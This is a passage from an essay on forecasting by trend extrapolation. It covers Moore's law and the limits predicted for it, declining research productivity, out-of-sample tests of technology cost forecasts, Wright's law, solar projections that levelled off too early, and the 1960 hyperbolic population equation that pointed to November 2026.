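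Henderson points out that if X-ray machines had arrived on schedule, historians could have said that the physics had predicted their arrival. Companies invested because they believed that prediction, and IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.

Later forecasts named other limits. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) looked back at several, and the 2012 version of Wikipedia's article *Moore's law* included one by the industry's planners. Scientific American's *Moore's Law* (2012), IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015) and The Christian Science Monitor's *Moore's law is coming to an end. Blame quantum uncertainty* (2016) contained others.

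| Date | Limit or forecast | Source | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Wavelength of light: nothing finer than about 1.4 µm | Henderson | Optical machines printed well below 1 µm by the early 1990s |
| Early 1990s | Wavelength again: about 0.2 µm, within three or four years | Henderson | Engineers worked around it for two more decades |
| 1995 | Factory cost: money would increasingly set the pace | Moore | Costs kept rising and most firms dropped out, but density kept growing |
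| 1999 | Heat: rapidly rising power per unit area | Semiconductor Engineering | Clock speeds stalled from about 2004 |
| About 2004 | Defects: fewer working chips in each generation | Semiconductor Engineering | Good yields five generations later |
| 2010 | Slower growth from the end of 2013 | *Moore's law* | Intel said in 2015 that its doublings took about two and a half years |
| 2012 | Physical limits: trouble in about a decade | Scientific American | Density grew more slowly but did not stop growing |
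| 2015 | Lithography cost: transistors would stop getting cheaper | IEEE Spectrum | Plausible for the newest chips, but hard to confirm |
| 2016 | Quantum uncertainty in very small parts | The Christian Science Monitor | Density kept growing, more slowly |

Moore told lithographers in 1995 that he could not see conventional optics going beyond 0.18 µm (180 nanometres), and admitted that he and others had said the same about one micrometre. Optical machines eventually reached the 14-nanometre generation, according to SemiWiki, though generation names no longer match any measured part of a transistor. Engineers used shorter ultraviolet wavelengths, put water between the lens and the wafer, and printed the finest layers in several passes. Machines using extreme ultraviolet light, the long-planned successor, were not used in volume production until around 2019.

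The limits that engineers worked around mostly depended on something they could change, such as lens size or defect density. Moore's limit on gains from clever chip design was different, because the unused area of a chip cannot fall below zero. In 1995 he applied the same kind of argument to revenue. Chip sales had been about 0.1% of world output in 1986, and their growth rate implied 1% by 2005, 10% by 2025 and all of it by mid-century. Moore said he would be surprised if the share went much above 1%, so revenue growth had to slow. SPIE's *FAB Expectations* put sales at about $250 billion a year in 2008, roughly 0.4% of world output.

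Even a limit that is certain to exist may be too distant to help predict when a trend will end. Nobody can build a transistor smaller than an atom, but a forecaster who knew that in 1975 could not have used it to predict what would happen by 1995, or even by 2025.

### When clock speeds stopped rising

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. The IBM engineer Robert Dennard worked out why in the 1970s. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 70% of its old size and cut its voltage by the same proportion, it takes up half the area and can switch about 1.4 times as fast. The energy per switch is proportional to the transistor's capacitance, which falls to 70%, times its voltage squared, which falls to about half. Each switch therefore uses about 34% of the old energy, and at 1.4 times the speed the transistor uses about half the old power.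 Because power and area both halve, the heat per square millimetre stays the same. This relation, called Dennard scaling, let each generation of chips hold twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, without getting hotter.

Shrinking transistors without increasing the heat per square millimetre depended on lowering the voltage. IEEE Spectrum explains that once transistors shrank below about 100 nanometres, in the early 2000s, current leaked through them even when they were switched off. Engineers could no longer cut the voltage much, because they needed it to hold the transistors firmly off. At a fixed voltage, the energy per switch falls only to 70% of its previous value with each generation. If the transistor also runs 1.4 times as fast, its power hardly changes while its area halves, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. Chip designers gave up most of the extra speed and used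 the additional transistors to put several processors on one chip.

Semiconductor Engineering reports that processor clock speeds doubled about every 18 months from the late 1980s to 2002, after which the trend abruptly broke. In April 2002 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, forecast chips with 10 billion transistors running at 30 gigahertz (GHz) by 2010. His speed forecast was well below the trend line, which would have gone from about 2.5 GHz in 2002 to roughly 100 GHz in 2010. Intel released a 3.8 GHz processor in November 2004, and nearly ten years later standard commercial processors had not doubled that speed. His transistor forecast was much more accurate, as manufacturers could economically put more than 10 billion on a chip by 2015.

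The Lindy calculation would have given a 15-year-old line a 65% chance of lasting until 2010. But in 1999 Fred Pollack, who ran microprocessor research at Intel, had already plotted where the power trend was heading, with a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun as reference points. His chart gave good reason to doubt the clock-speed line but not the transistor line. It did not show when the clock-speed line would break.

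Whether Moore's law ended in the mid-2000s depends on what the name refers to. Moore originally plotted the number of components per chip at the lowest cost per component. People have since used the name for the largest number of components on any chip, the number per square millimetre, the cost of a transistor and the speed of a processor. Moore said in 1995 that the name had come to mean almost anything in the industry that made a straight line on a logarithmic plot. In 2016 the Christian Science Monitor announced that the law's end was approaching, but it described the law as a doubling of processor speeds, and those had stalled more than a decade earlier.

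### Density, cost and computing per dollar in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia's largest AI chip had 54 billion transistors in 2020, and its 2026 chip, Rubin, has 336 billion. The count therefore doubled about every 27 months, close to Moore's two years. But the 2020 chip was a single piece of silicon, while Rubin joins two pieces, each about as large as a lithography machine can print. The number of transistors on each piece only tripled, so density took about 44 months to double. Much of the growth again came from larger chips, one of the sources of growth in Moore's 1975 breakdown.

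The cost of a transistor is its area multiplied by the cost of making each unit of area. For decades chipmakers kept the cost of finished silicon per square centimetre nearly constant, so smaller transistors were cheaper. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2015 that the cost per square centimetre had been rising by about 10% a year while the area per transistor shrank by about 25% a year. Multiplying 1.10 by 0.75 gives 0.825, so each transistor still became about 17% cheaper every year.

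The shrinkage has since slowed. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began volume production of its 2-nanometre generation in late 2025 and says this generation fits about 15% more transistors into a given area than the previous one. With two to three years between generations, the area per transistor falls by only about 5 to 7% a year. If the cost of silicon still rises by 10% a year, the newest transistors are getting more expensive. TSMC does not publish its costs, so outsiders cannot tell from its density figures whether this is happening.

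Computing per dollar has kept improving. Epoch AI has estimated a gain of about 30% a year for AI chips at a fixed numerical precision, or a doubling in a little over two and a half years. Chips built for neural network arithmetic can do more with the same number of transistors, and less precise arithmetic adds a further gain. An AI forecaster would care most about the trend in computing per dollar, which can continue for a while after transistors stop getting cheaper.

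### A forecast that became a target

Moore's law lasted partly because companies organised their work around it. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore used the law to direct research, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel relied on other firms for the new materials and machines it needed to keep up with the law. Moore and his associates therefore promoted it across the industry and helped set up national and then international technology roadmaps, which fixed the direction and pace of innovation.

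A roadmap coordinates suppliers by giving them a shared schedule. A new generation of chips needs better lenses, coatings, masks and factory equipment at the same time, and a lens maker has little reason to finish early if the coatings will be late. Mollick (2006) describes the resulting loop, in which companies turn the prediction into a production goal and then confirm it by meeting that goal.

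The chip industry planned around Moore's law, which weakens the comparison with other trend lines. Chip density would probably have grown differently if the industry had planned for a three-year doubling, whereas hydrogen would have emitted the same wavelengths if nobody had read Balmer's paper. The long record of Moore's law therefore partly reflects successful planning, and a forecaster who relies on it should watch whether the companies still believe in the schedule and can pay for it.

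The roadmaps did not control everything, though. Semiconductor Engineering notes that manufacturers tended to introduce new generations earlier than the international roadmap projected, so competition must have mattered as well. Nor could any target restore Dennard scaling. Intel never reached the 30 GHz it had forecast, despite having a strong incentive and a very large budget to do so.

### Eighteen times the researchers

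The straight line also concealed a steep rise in research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured it using a simple definition:

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

For Moore's law, the growth rate is how fast the number of transistors on a chip grows. The effective number of researchers is total research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. This is the number of such workers the money could have hired, even if some of it was spent on equipment. Less talented researchers get less weight, as long as firms pay them less.

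Bloom and colleagues treated the growth rate as constant at 35% a year, the continuously compounded rate that doubles a quantity in two years. They then added up research spending from 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers, and found that the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

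Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant, so a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing exponentially. If that had been true of chips, 18 times as many researchers would have cut the doubling time from two years to about 40 days. At 2014 productivity, the research effort of 1971 would have produced growth of only 1.9% a year, or one doubling in about 36 years.

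The fall is large in every version of the calculation, but its size depends on whose research spending is counted. The narrowest measure weights each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and gives a factor of 8. A broad measure gives 26. Counting only Intel gives 347, but that mostly reflects the growth of Intel, which accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. The calculation also assumes that twice as many researchers have twice as many ideas. If researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work, so that output rises with their number to the power of three quarters, the factor of 18 becomes about 9.

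Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their figures might understate research in the early years, which would exaggerate the decline. They tried to reduce this error by including firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild. Useful ideas from outside the industry would have the opposite effect, by making chip research look more productive than it was.

Research productivity has also fallen outside the chip industry. In raising seed yields it fell by about 5% a year, and the rate was similar for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It fell in more than 85% of the individual firms sampled. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The declines in chips and crops are evidence against economists' earlier suggestion that the national figures were misleading because new researchers might be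 working on new products while productivity stayed constant within each one.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense, and the next doubling adds as many transistors as all the earlier ones together, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people than the first. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, and write that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The objection matters for judging whether researchers have become worse at their jobs, but much less for extending the trend line, because a forecaster needs to know how much research effort continued exponential growth will require.

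On these figures, another 43 years of Moore's law at the old rate would require another 18-fold rise in research effort if the decline continued. Nobody could have learned this from the transistor counts. But the rise in effort also depended on the trend. As The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* (2016) describes it, better chips enlarged the market, and the extra sales paid for more research. An analyst in 1971 who projected research budgets without allowing for this feedback would have predicted a slowdown far too early.

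### The selection problem

Moore's law is famous because it lasted, and few people would remember the 1965 article if the trend had broken in 1968. In *Moore's Law at Forty*, Moore (2006) recalled that others were also making projections at the time. In 1964 a conference panel of executives from leading chipmakers looked at the industry's future, and The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* mentions a rival forecast from Westinghouse's Knowles. Someone who cites Moore's law to show that trend lines deserve trust is choosing a forecast already known to have succeeded.

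Other trends in the same industry did not last. Clock speed grew exponentially for about 15 years and then stalled. Yearly doubling of components lasted about 16 years. Growth in the industry's share of world output also slowed. The name "Moore's law" survived partly because people applied it to different quantities over time. In 2015 IEEE Spectrum proposed a further version, about combining different functions on one chip, but conceded that it would offer no regular, predictable path. Forecasters cannot test a law's predictions if its meaning changes whenever the old trend falters.

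Lists of failed predictions that Moore's law would end are also selective, as Alexander's was. They tend to leave out Moore's correct 1975 forecast and Pollack's warning about power. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research joked that the number of people predicting the law's death doubles every two years, but nobody seems to have counted how many named a specific trend line, a limit and a date.

Moore's law still gives defenders of trend lines substantial support. A line through five points gave a forecast that was within a factor of two after ten years, while experts who relied on the current state of engineering repeatedly underestimated what other engineers would do. Those who want a causal explanation can answer that the line alone would have been 500 times too high by 1995, and that heat gave a reason to distrust the trend in clock speeds while still trusting the one in transistor counts. Moore's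 law can't show how often a trend that has held for ten years holds for another ten. That requires a large sample of technologies, chosen without regard to whether their trends held.

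## Cost records of dozens of technologies: how well plain extrapolation predicts

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested out-of-sample forecasts of the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to milk, without using any information about why the costs fell. Many of the forecasts missed by a wide margin, but the errors grew with the forecast horizon much as a simple formula predicts. A forecaster can therefore estimate in advance how wrong an extrapolated cost trend is likely to be.

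### Costs as a random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from a database started at the Santa Fe Institute, whose compilers gathered whatever cost records they could find. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, corn and nuclear power. Of the remaining 53, 39 were chemicals or metals. Milk got about 2% cheaper each year, solar modules about 10% and transistors about 40%.

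An ordinary trend line treats a year above or below it as a temporary departure, so the forecast goes straight back to the line. Farmer and Lafond assumed instead that costs follow a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost, and it is negative when costs fall. A random shock also changes the cost each year, and its effect is permanent. For example, if expensive raw materials raise the cost one year, the forecaster expects the usual rate of decline from that higher cost. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, measures how erratic a technology's costs are.

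The method averages the last m yearly changes and extends that average into the future. If a cost has fallen from 100 to 50 in seven years, the forecast is 25 after another seven. Only the first and last values matter, because the ones in between cancel out in the average.

Farmer and Lafond applied this rule at every past date with at least six years of data, using only the latest six years (five yearly changes) to forecast every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 out-of-sample forecasts. They could not pool the raw errors, because a 30% error is ordinary for transistors but enormous for milk. So they divided each error by the K estimated from the same six years, which put all the technologies on one scale.

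### How the errors grow

Over a horizon of τ years, τ new shocks arrive. Each has variance K², so together they add K²τ. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only m noisy changes, so the estimate has a variance of K²/m. The forecast repeats that mistake in each of the τ years, and since variance goes with the square of the error, this adds K²τ²/m. The total is

error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

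Someone who dates the current AI trend from 2019 and forecasts to 2033 has roughly m = 7 and τ = 7. The bracket is then 7 + 49/7 = 14, and half of that comes from uncertainty about the slope. A forecaster who knew the true slope would reduce the typical error by only about 30%, because the future shocks would remain.

The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula implies. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to correlated shocks. One year of unusually slow progress makes another more likely, so the shocks cancel out less than independent ones would. Their corrected model adds a fraction θ of the previous year's shock to each year's change, which multiplies the variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²) for long records and horizons. The θ that best fitted the errors, 0.63, gives a multiplier of 1.9.

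Farmer and Lafond chose θ to fit the errors, so the match in overall size is unsurprising. The fact that one value worked at horizons from one year to 20 is better evidence for the model. But the individual cost records suggest a θ of only about 0.25, which is too low to account for the pooled errors, and Farmer and Lafond could not establish that their model was correctly specified.

The table applies the full correction to a technology as erratic as solar modules (K = 0.15). An error factor of 2 means that the actual cost will be more than double or less than half the forecast about one time in three.

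| Yearly changes in the record (m) | Years ahead (τ) | τ + τ²/m | Share due to the slope | Typical error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 14 | 50% | 2.1 |
| 7 | 14 | 42 | 67% | 3.6 |
| 33 | 7 | 8.5 | 18% | 1.8 |
| 33 | 17 | 25.8 | 34% | 2.8 |

If a technology's cost has fallen by 10% a year for seven years, extrapolation predicts that it will halve over the next seven, with about a one-in-six chance that it will not fall at all. The last row matches Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar modules from 2013 to 2030. They predicted a fall of about 80%, with about a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

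These error estimates already allow for breaks in the trend, because several technologies in the sample had clear breaks and the resulting forecast errors were pooled with the rest. The Lindy calculation gives the chance that a trend will change, but not how far off the forecast will be if it does.

Farmer and Lafond also tested forecasts based on records of 4 to 16 yearly changes. Longer records gave smaller errors, roughly as the formula predicts. If rates of improvement had changed a lot over time, the older data would have made the forecasts less accurate, so this is decent evidence that the rates were fairly stable. At horizons beyond 11 years, though, costs tended to fall a little less than forecast. Some of the trend lines may have been flattening, but few records are long enough to test this.

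### Lines in time and lines in production

Moore's law, generalised to mean that a cost falls by a constant percentage each year, contains no driver. Wright's law does. It comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft, and it holds that cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production, the total made so far, doubles:

cost = constant × (cumulative production)^(−w)

For solar modules w is about 0.38, so each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.38) ≈ 0.77, a 23% fall. The usual explanation is that firms learn by making things. Economists also call the relation an experience curve.

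Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four alternatives on 62 technologies, again by forecasting from past dates. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Accuracy depended far more on the technology than on the law used. One alternative, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. Adding a driver to a model can make its forecasts worse when the records are this short.

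The two laws performed so similarly because production usually grows at a steady percentage rate. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, Wright's law makes cost fall at the constant rate w × r, which is Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows how closely this can hold for solar. Cumulative production grew at 31.8% a year (continuously compounded) and w was 0.380, which gives a predicted cost decline of 12.1% a year. The decline measured directly from prices was also 12.1% a year.

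Adding up production over many years also smooths it. If yearly production grows by 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, cumulative production also grows by about 10% a year, but with a standard deviation of only about 2 points. Cumulative production is therefore hard to distinguish from a straight line when plotted against time on a logarithmic scale.

Lafond and colleagues extended the error analysis to Wright's law, using 51 of the 53 technologies. They gave the Wright forecasts the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster would have, but the forecasts were still only slightly more accurate than lines fitted to dates. When production grows perfectly steadily, both methods have the same error formula, τ + τ²/m. So even perfect knowledge of a driver adds little to a forecast while that driver keeps growing at its usual rate.

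The two laws give different forecasts when the growth rate of cumulative production changes. If growth in cumulative solar production halved, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by about 6% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 12%. After ten years, costs would be 55% of their starting level under Wright's law and 30% under Moore's. Nagy and colleagues could not tell which law would predict better in such a case, because their database had too few technologies whose production departed from exponential growth.

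Lafond and colleagues therefore recommend extrapolating the trend over time for business as usual, and using Wright's law for policy, where a government might deliberately raise production. They add that Wright's law is useful for policy only if production really causes costs to fall, which nobody has established. Lower prices increase sales, so falling costs may cause some of the growth in production. Other researchers have found large improvements in technologies with hardly any production, and steady cost declines in fields where patenting, another measure of experience, did not grow exponentially.

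Forecasters who accept Wright's law still have to decide what counts as experience. For electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen, costs in a region might fall with worldwide production or only with that region's, and the parts of a plant might improve together or separately. *The structure of technological learning* finds that such choices can substantially change electrolyser forecasts even when the learning rate stays the same.

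### Experts against extrapolation

Specialists know about factories, materials and research programmes that a price record leaves out, which might help them predict costs better than extrapolation does. Meng and colleagues (2021) tested this for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They compared expert elicitations, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of likely future costs, with forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws made at various past dates, and scored them all against actual costs in 2019.

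Extrapolation produced ranges that contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and its middle estimates were closer to that cost. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models', so the experts seem to have been overconfident as well as less accurate.

But both kinds of forecast underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that widespread policies, along with social and market forces, caused structural change across the energy sector. An analyst who had foreseen the effect of those policies could have beaten the extrapolations by forecasting faster progress. The six results are also less independent than they look, because one wave of policy affected many of the technologies at once.

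The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir suggested to Quartz that the experts were cautious because anyone who predicts an 80% price fall within ten years risks ridicule, even though solar power has already had one. Experts have also been too optimistic about new technology. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Nuclear costs were rising, so in both cases the experts expected less change than occurred.

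Extrapolation cannot be used for a technology without a cost record, and CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* points out that expert judgement is then often the only source available. Experts may do better if researchers ask them about a technology's design instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts how complex a design was and how much each installation had to be customised. They then looked up how fast costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings, which combined the experts' knowledge about causes with historical data. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%.

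### Solar power and the line bent too early

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* faults official forecasts for showing solar growth leveling off too early. Those forecasts appeared in the *World Energy Outlook*, a yearly report from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body.

Forecasts of solar costs had the same fault. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams whose models inform international climate policy. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 on the average projection, and at least $54 on all of them. Extending solar's long-run decline of about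 10% a year would have given $35, which is also too high but much closer to the actual cost of about $20.

The modellers call these figures projections for comparing policies, not forecasts. Many of the models did include Wright's law. But in such a model, cheaper solar power spreads faster, which makes it cheaper still, and it can take over the energy system implausibly quickly. To prevent this, modellers capped the speed of deployment and set floors below which costs could not fall. Actual costs then fell below one floor after another. Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for such floors and use none in their own forecasts.

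The modellers were right that some limit must exist but had poor evidence about where it was, as did those who predicted early limits on optical lithography. A causal account with a guessed limit can predict less accurately than a trend line with no limit.

There is also a statistical reason why S-curves fitted to early data level off too soon. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, simulated 10,000 S-curves with a known ceiling, added noise, and fitted curves to the early part of each. When the data stopped at 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was about 40% of the true value. The underestimate persisted until the data covered 30 to 40% of the curve. Early data show mostly exponential growth, so a low ceiling fits them almost as well as a high one.

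Wagenvoort also tried minimising errors in the raw values, as Ge and colleagues did with their sigmoid for AI. The median estimate was then 70% of the true ceiling, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times as high, so an S-curve fitted this early is almost useless for predicting where it will level off.

Farmer and Lafond's extrapolation of solar output, rather than cost, also went wrong. Solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades and supplied about 0.22% of the world's primary energy (energy before conversion into electricity or motion). Total energy use was growing by 2.6% a year. If both trends continued, solar would supply 20% of primary energy by 2027. Farmer and Lafond presented this as an extrapolation without error bars, and warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. By 2024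 the extrapolation implied a share of about 7%, but the actual share was about 3%.

The official scenario of the time was still too low. Even in the IEA's high-renewables case, solar panels would generate only 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, and their share had already reached about 7% by 2024.

Wagenvoort's own forecast uses 120 historical growth curves to judge how technologies usually slow down, rather than fitting a ceiling to solar data alone. Its median for solar in 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, comparable to all the useful energy the world consumes today and higher than in nearly all the scenarios assessed by the UN's climate panel. The 90% interval runs from 13,000 to 470,000. For wind, the same method gives about 5,000 terawatt-hours, less than many of those scenarios assume, so official scenarios do not always show growth slowing too early.

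### What the sample leaves out

These databases include only technologies whose costs someone recorded for years, and people tend to publish a cost curve when it shows progress. Way and colleagues write that the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 non-improving technologies on the basis of the whole record, which a forecaster partway through it could not have seen. A technology whose cost fell for ten years and then climbed back might have failed their test, and its failed forecasts would then have been excluded from the results. Most of the chemical records stop around 1972, when the consulting firm that compiled them published its book, so they would not show any later slowdown.

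The 6,391 forecasts also amount to fewer than 6,391 independent tests, since forecasts from neighbouring years share most of their data. American milk, with a 79-year record, accounts for about a fifth of the forecasts. Only nine technologies have records long enough for a 20-year forecast. The broad pattern held when Farmer and Lafond gave each technology equal weight or dropped half of the technologies at random.

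All but a few of the records measure cost per unit, such as dollars per watt. The cost can halve many times while a watt stays the same. Some units are less stable, since a television set from 1970 is not the same product as one from 1950. Measures of AI capability have a less natural unit, because testers choose the tasks and decide how to score them. Computing per dollar is the AI trend most like these records, and the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is much less like them.

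AI trends are also unusually fast. Only five of the 53 technologies improved by much more than 12% a year: laser diodes, memory chips, transistors, hard disks and DNA sequencing. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with its cost halving about every ten months. The length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every seven months by METR's measure, which is faster than anything in the sample.

Technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, roughly in proportion to their rate of improvement. In a typical year, the shock equaled about three quarters of a year's progress. If that held for METR's line, a seven-year forecast from a seven-year record would typically be off by nearly four years' progress, or six to seven doublings. But this estimate extends the pattern to faster progress than the data cover, and the scatter in the AI measures themselves is better evidence of how erratic those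 measures are.

Nagy and colleagues say that annual production rarely fell much in their data, and Lafond and colleagues kept only technologies whose production had grown. Their results show how well extrapolating costs works while production, a main driver, keeps growing, but they include very few cases in which production stopped growing. This is the most important gap for anyone who expects AI's drivers to hit limits.

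## The 1960 population equation that pointed to November 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an equation in *Science* for the size of the human population. It matched estimates going back to the time of Christ and gave an infinite population for Friday, 13 November 2026. The population record looked far longer than the technology cost records, but the drivers of population then changed, which did not happen in most of the cost records. The 1960 paper also offered a cause, so it tests causal accounts as well as curve fitting.

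### Growth that becomes infinite on a date

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the year 0 to 1958, and fitted

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The bottom of the fraction is the number of years left until a fixed date, raised to a power very close to 1. As the years run out, N goes to infinity. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and they call a curve of this shape hyperbolic.

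Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time, so it never reaches infinity at a finite date. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In 1960, the equation put the singularity, the point where the population becomes infinite, 67 years away. The next doubling would take about 33 years, the one after that about 17, then 8, and infinitely many would fit in before the end of 2026. On a logarithmic plot the curve bends upwards, but 1/N, where N is the population, plotted against time is a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, uses this plot to look for hyperbolic growth.

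*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* points out that a growth rate proportional to any positive power of the population generally produces a singularity. Even with a power of only 0.1, each doubling would take 93% as long as the last, so the population would still become infinite in a finite time. Some forecasters have fitted curves like these to measures of AI progress.

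The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), notes that the 1960 paper gave the date a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

### How good was the record?

The equation typically differed from the 24 estimates by about 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues added that Charlemagne, with the population figures of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They themselves had to extrapolate only 4% beyond the last data point, measured in years. But the record contained four or five doublings of the population, and the equation required infinitely many more in the time that remained.

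The equation also fits early population poorly. It gives 95 million people for the year 0, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) puts the population at around 200 million for more than 500 years of antiquity. Yakovenko refitted the curve to modern data and found that this hyperbola holds only from about 1700 to 2000, and that population followed a much slower curve before then. The trend would then have been about 260 years old in 1960.

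The table compares the equation with current United Nations estimates. The last figure comes from *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | −8% |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.07 | −12% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 | +12% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 | +237% |
| November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 | |

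For decades the forecast looked too low. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists the follow-ups in *Science*. The mathematician James Serrin asked in July 1975 whether doomsday was on target, and Umpleby reported in 1987 that world population was "still ahead of schedule". The equation's prediction did not exceed the actual population until the mid-1990s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy around 1993.

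Growth rates show the break about twenty years earlier. The population took 14 years to go from 3 to 4 billion, and the next four billions took 13, 12, 12 and 11 years. The average growth rate fell with each added billion, even though the intervals look steady.

| Period | Growth rate in the equation | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1974 | 1.7% a year | 2.1% a year |
| 1974–1987 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
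| 1987–1999 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 1999–2011 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2011–2022 | 10.6% | 1.2% |

Actual population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s. When Serrin wrote, the total population was about 12% above the equation's prediction, but the growth rate had already fallen below the predicted rate. Anyone checking only the total would have become more confident in the equation just as the trend was ending.

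The Lindy calculation does very badly here. It gives a 1,958-year-old trend only a 0.5% chance of ending within ten years, and a 97% chance of lasting until November 2026, when the population would have to be infinite. Counting from 1700 instead raises the chance that the trend ends within ten years to only about 4%.

A defender of the curve can also move the date of the singularity. *Hominid evolution* (2010) reported that no significant deviation from the hyperbola was clearly observable yet, but favored a later date as a better match for the long run. With the original date, the equation gives 10.9 billion people for 2010, when about 7 billion were alive.

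An ordinary exponential would have produced a smaller error. When the world's population was passing 4 billion, the demographer Nathan Keyfitz calculated in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* (1977) that it would reach about 15 billion by 2050 at the growth rate of the time. The same rate gives nearly 10 billion for 2026, which is about a fifth too high.

### Why more people might mean faster growth

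Population models of the time usually assumed that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they compete for food, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people differ from flies because they can communicate. They form coalitions, until humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature, and a bigger coalition plays better. The growth rate should then rise with the population:

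growth rate = a₀ × N^(1/k)

This reasoning determined only the direction of the effect. The paper called the formula tentative and estimated both constants from the data, which gave a k of 0.99. The reasoning about coalitions would also have allowed a k of 5, which would have implied a much weaker feedback and a different date.

The economist Michael Kremer gave a more specific mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Once one person has invented something, everyone can use it. If each person is equally likely to invent, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast:

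growth rate of technology = g × population

Kremer's basic model then follows Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued around 1800 that people have more surviving children whenever income rises above subsistence. Better technology therefore raises the population until income is back where it started. Because the amount of land is fixed, each extra person adds less output than the last. If land accounts for half of output, doubling the technology supports four times as many people, and population grows at twice the rate of technology, or 2g × population. Because this growth rate is proportional to population, the population follows the hyperbola.

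The equation for technology assumes constant research productivity, which Bloom and colleagues later found to be false for chips and crops. Kremer also allowed for falling research productivity, and growth can still accelerate if the fall is slow enough.

Some of Kremer's evidence came from regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 Eurasia and Africa, which together had the most people, also had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out. This ranking matches what Kremer's model predicts, but it includes only five places, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available to farmers.

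### The missing response of births

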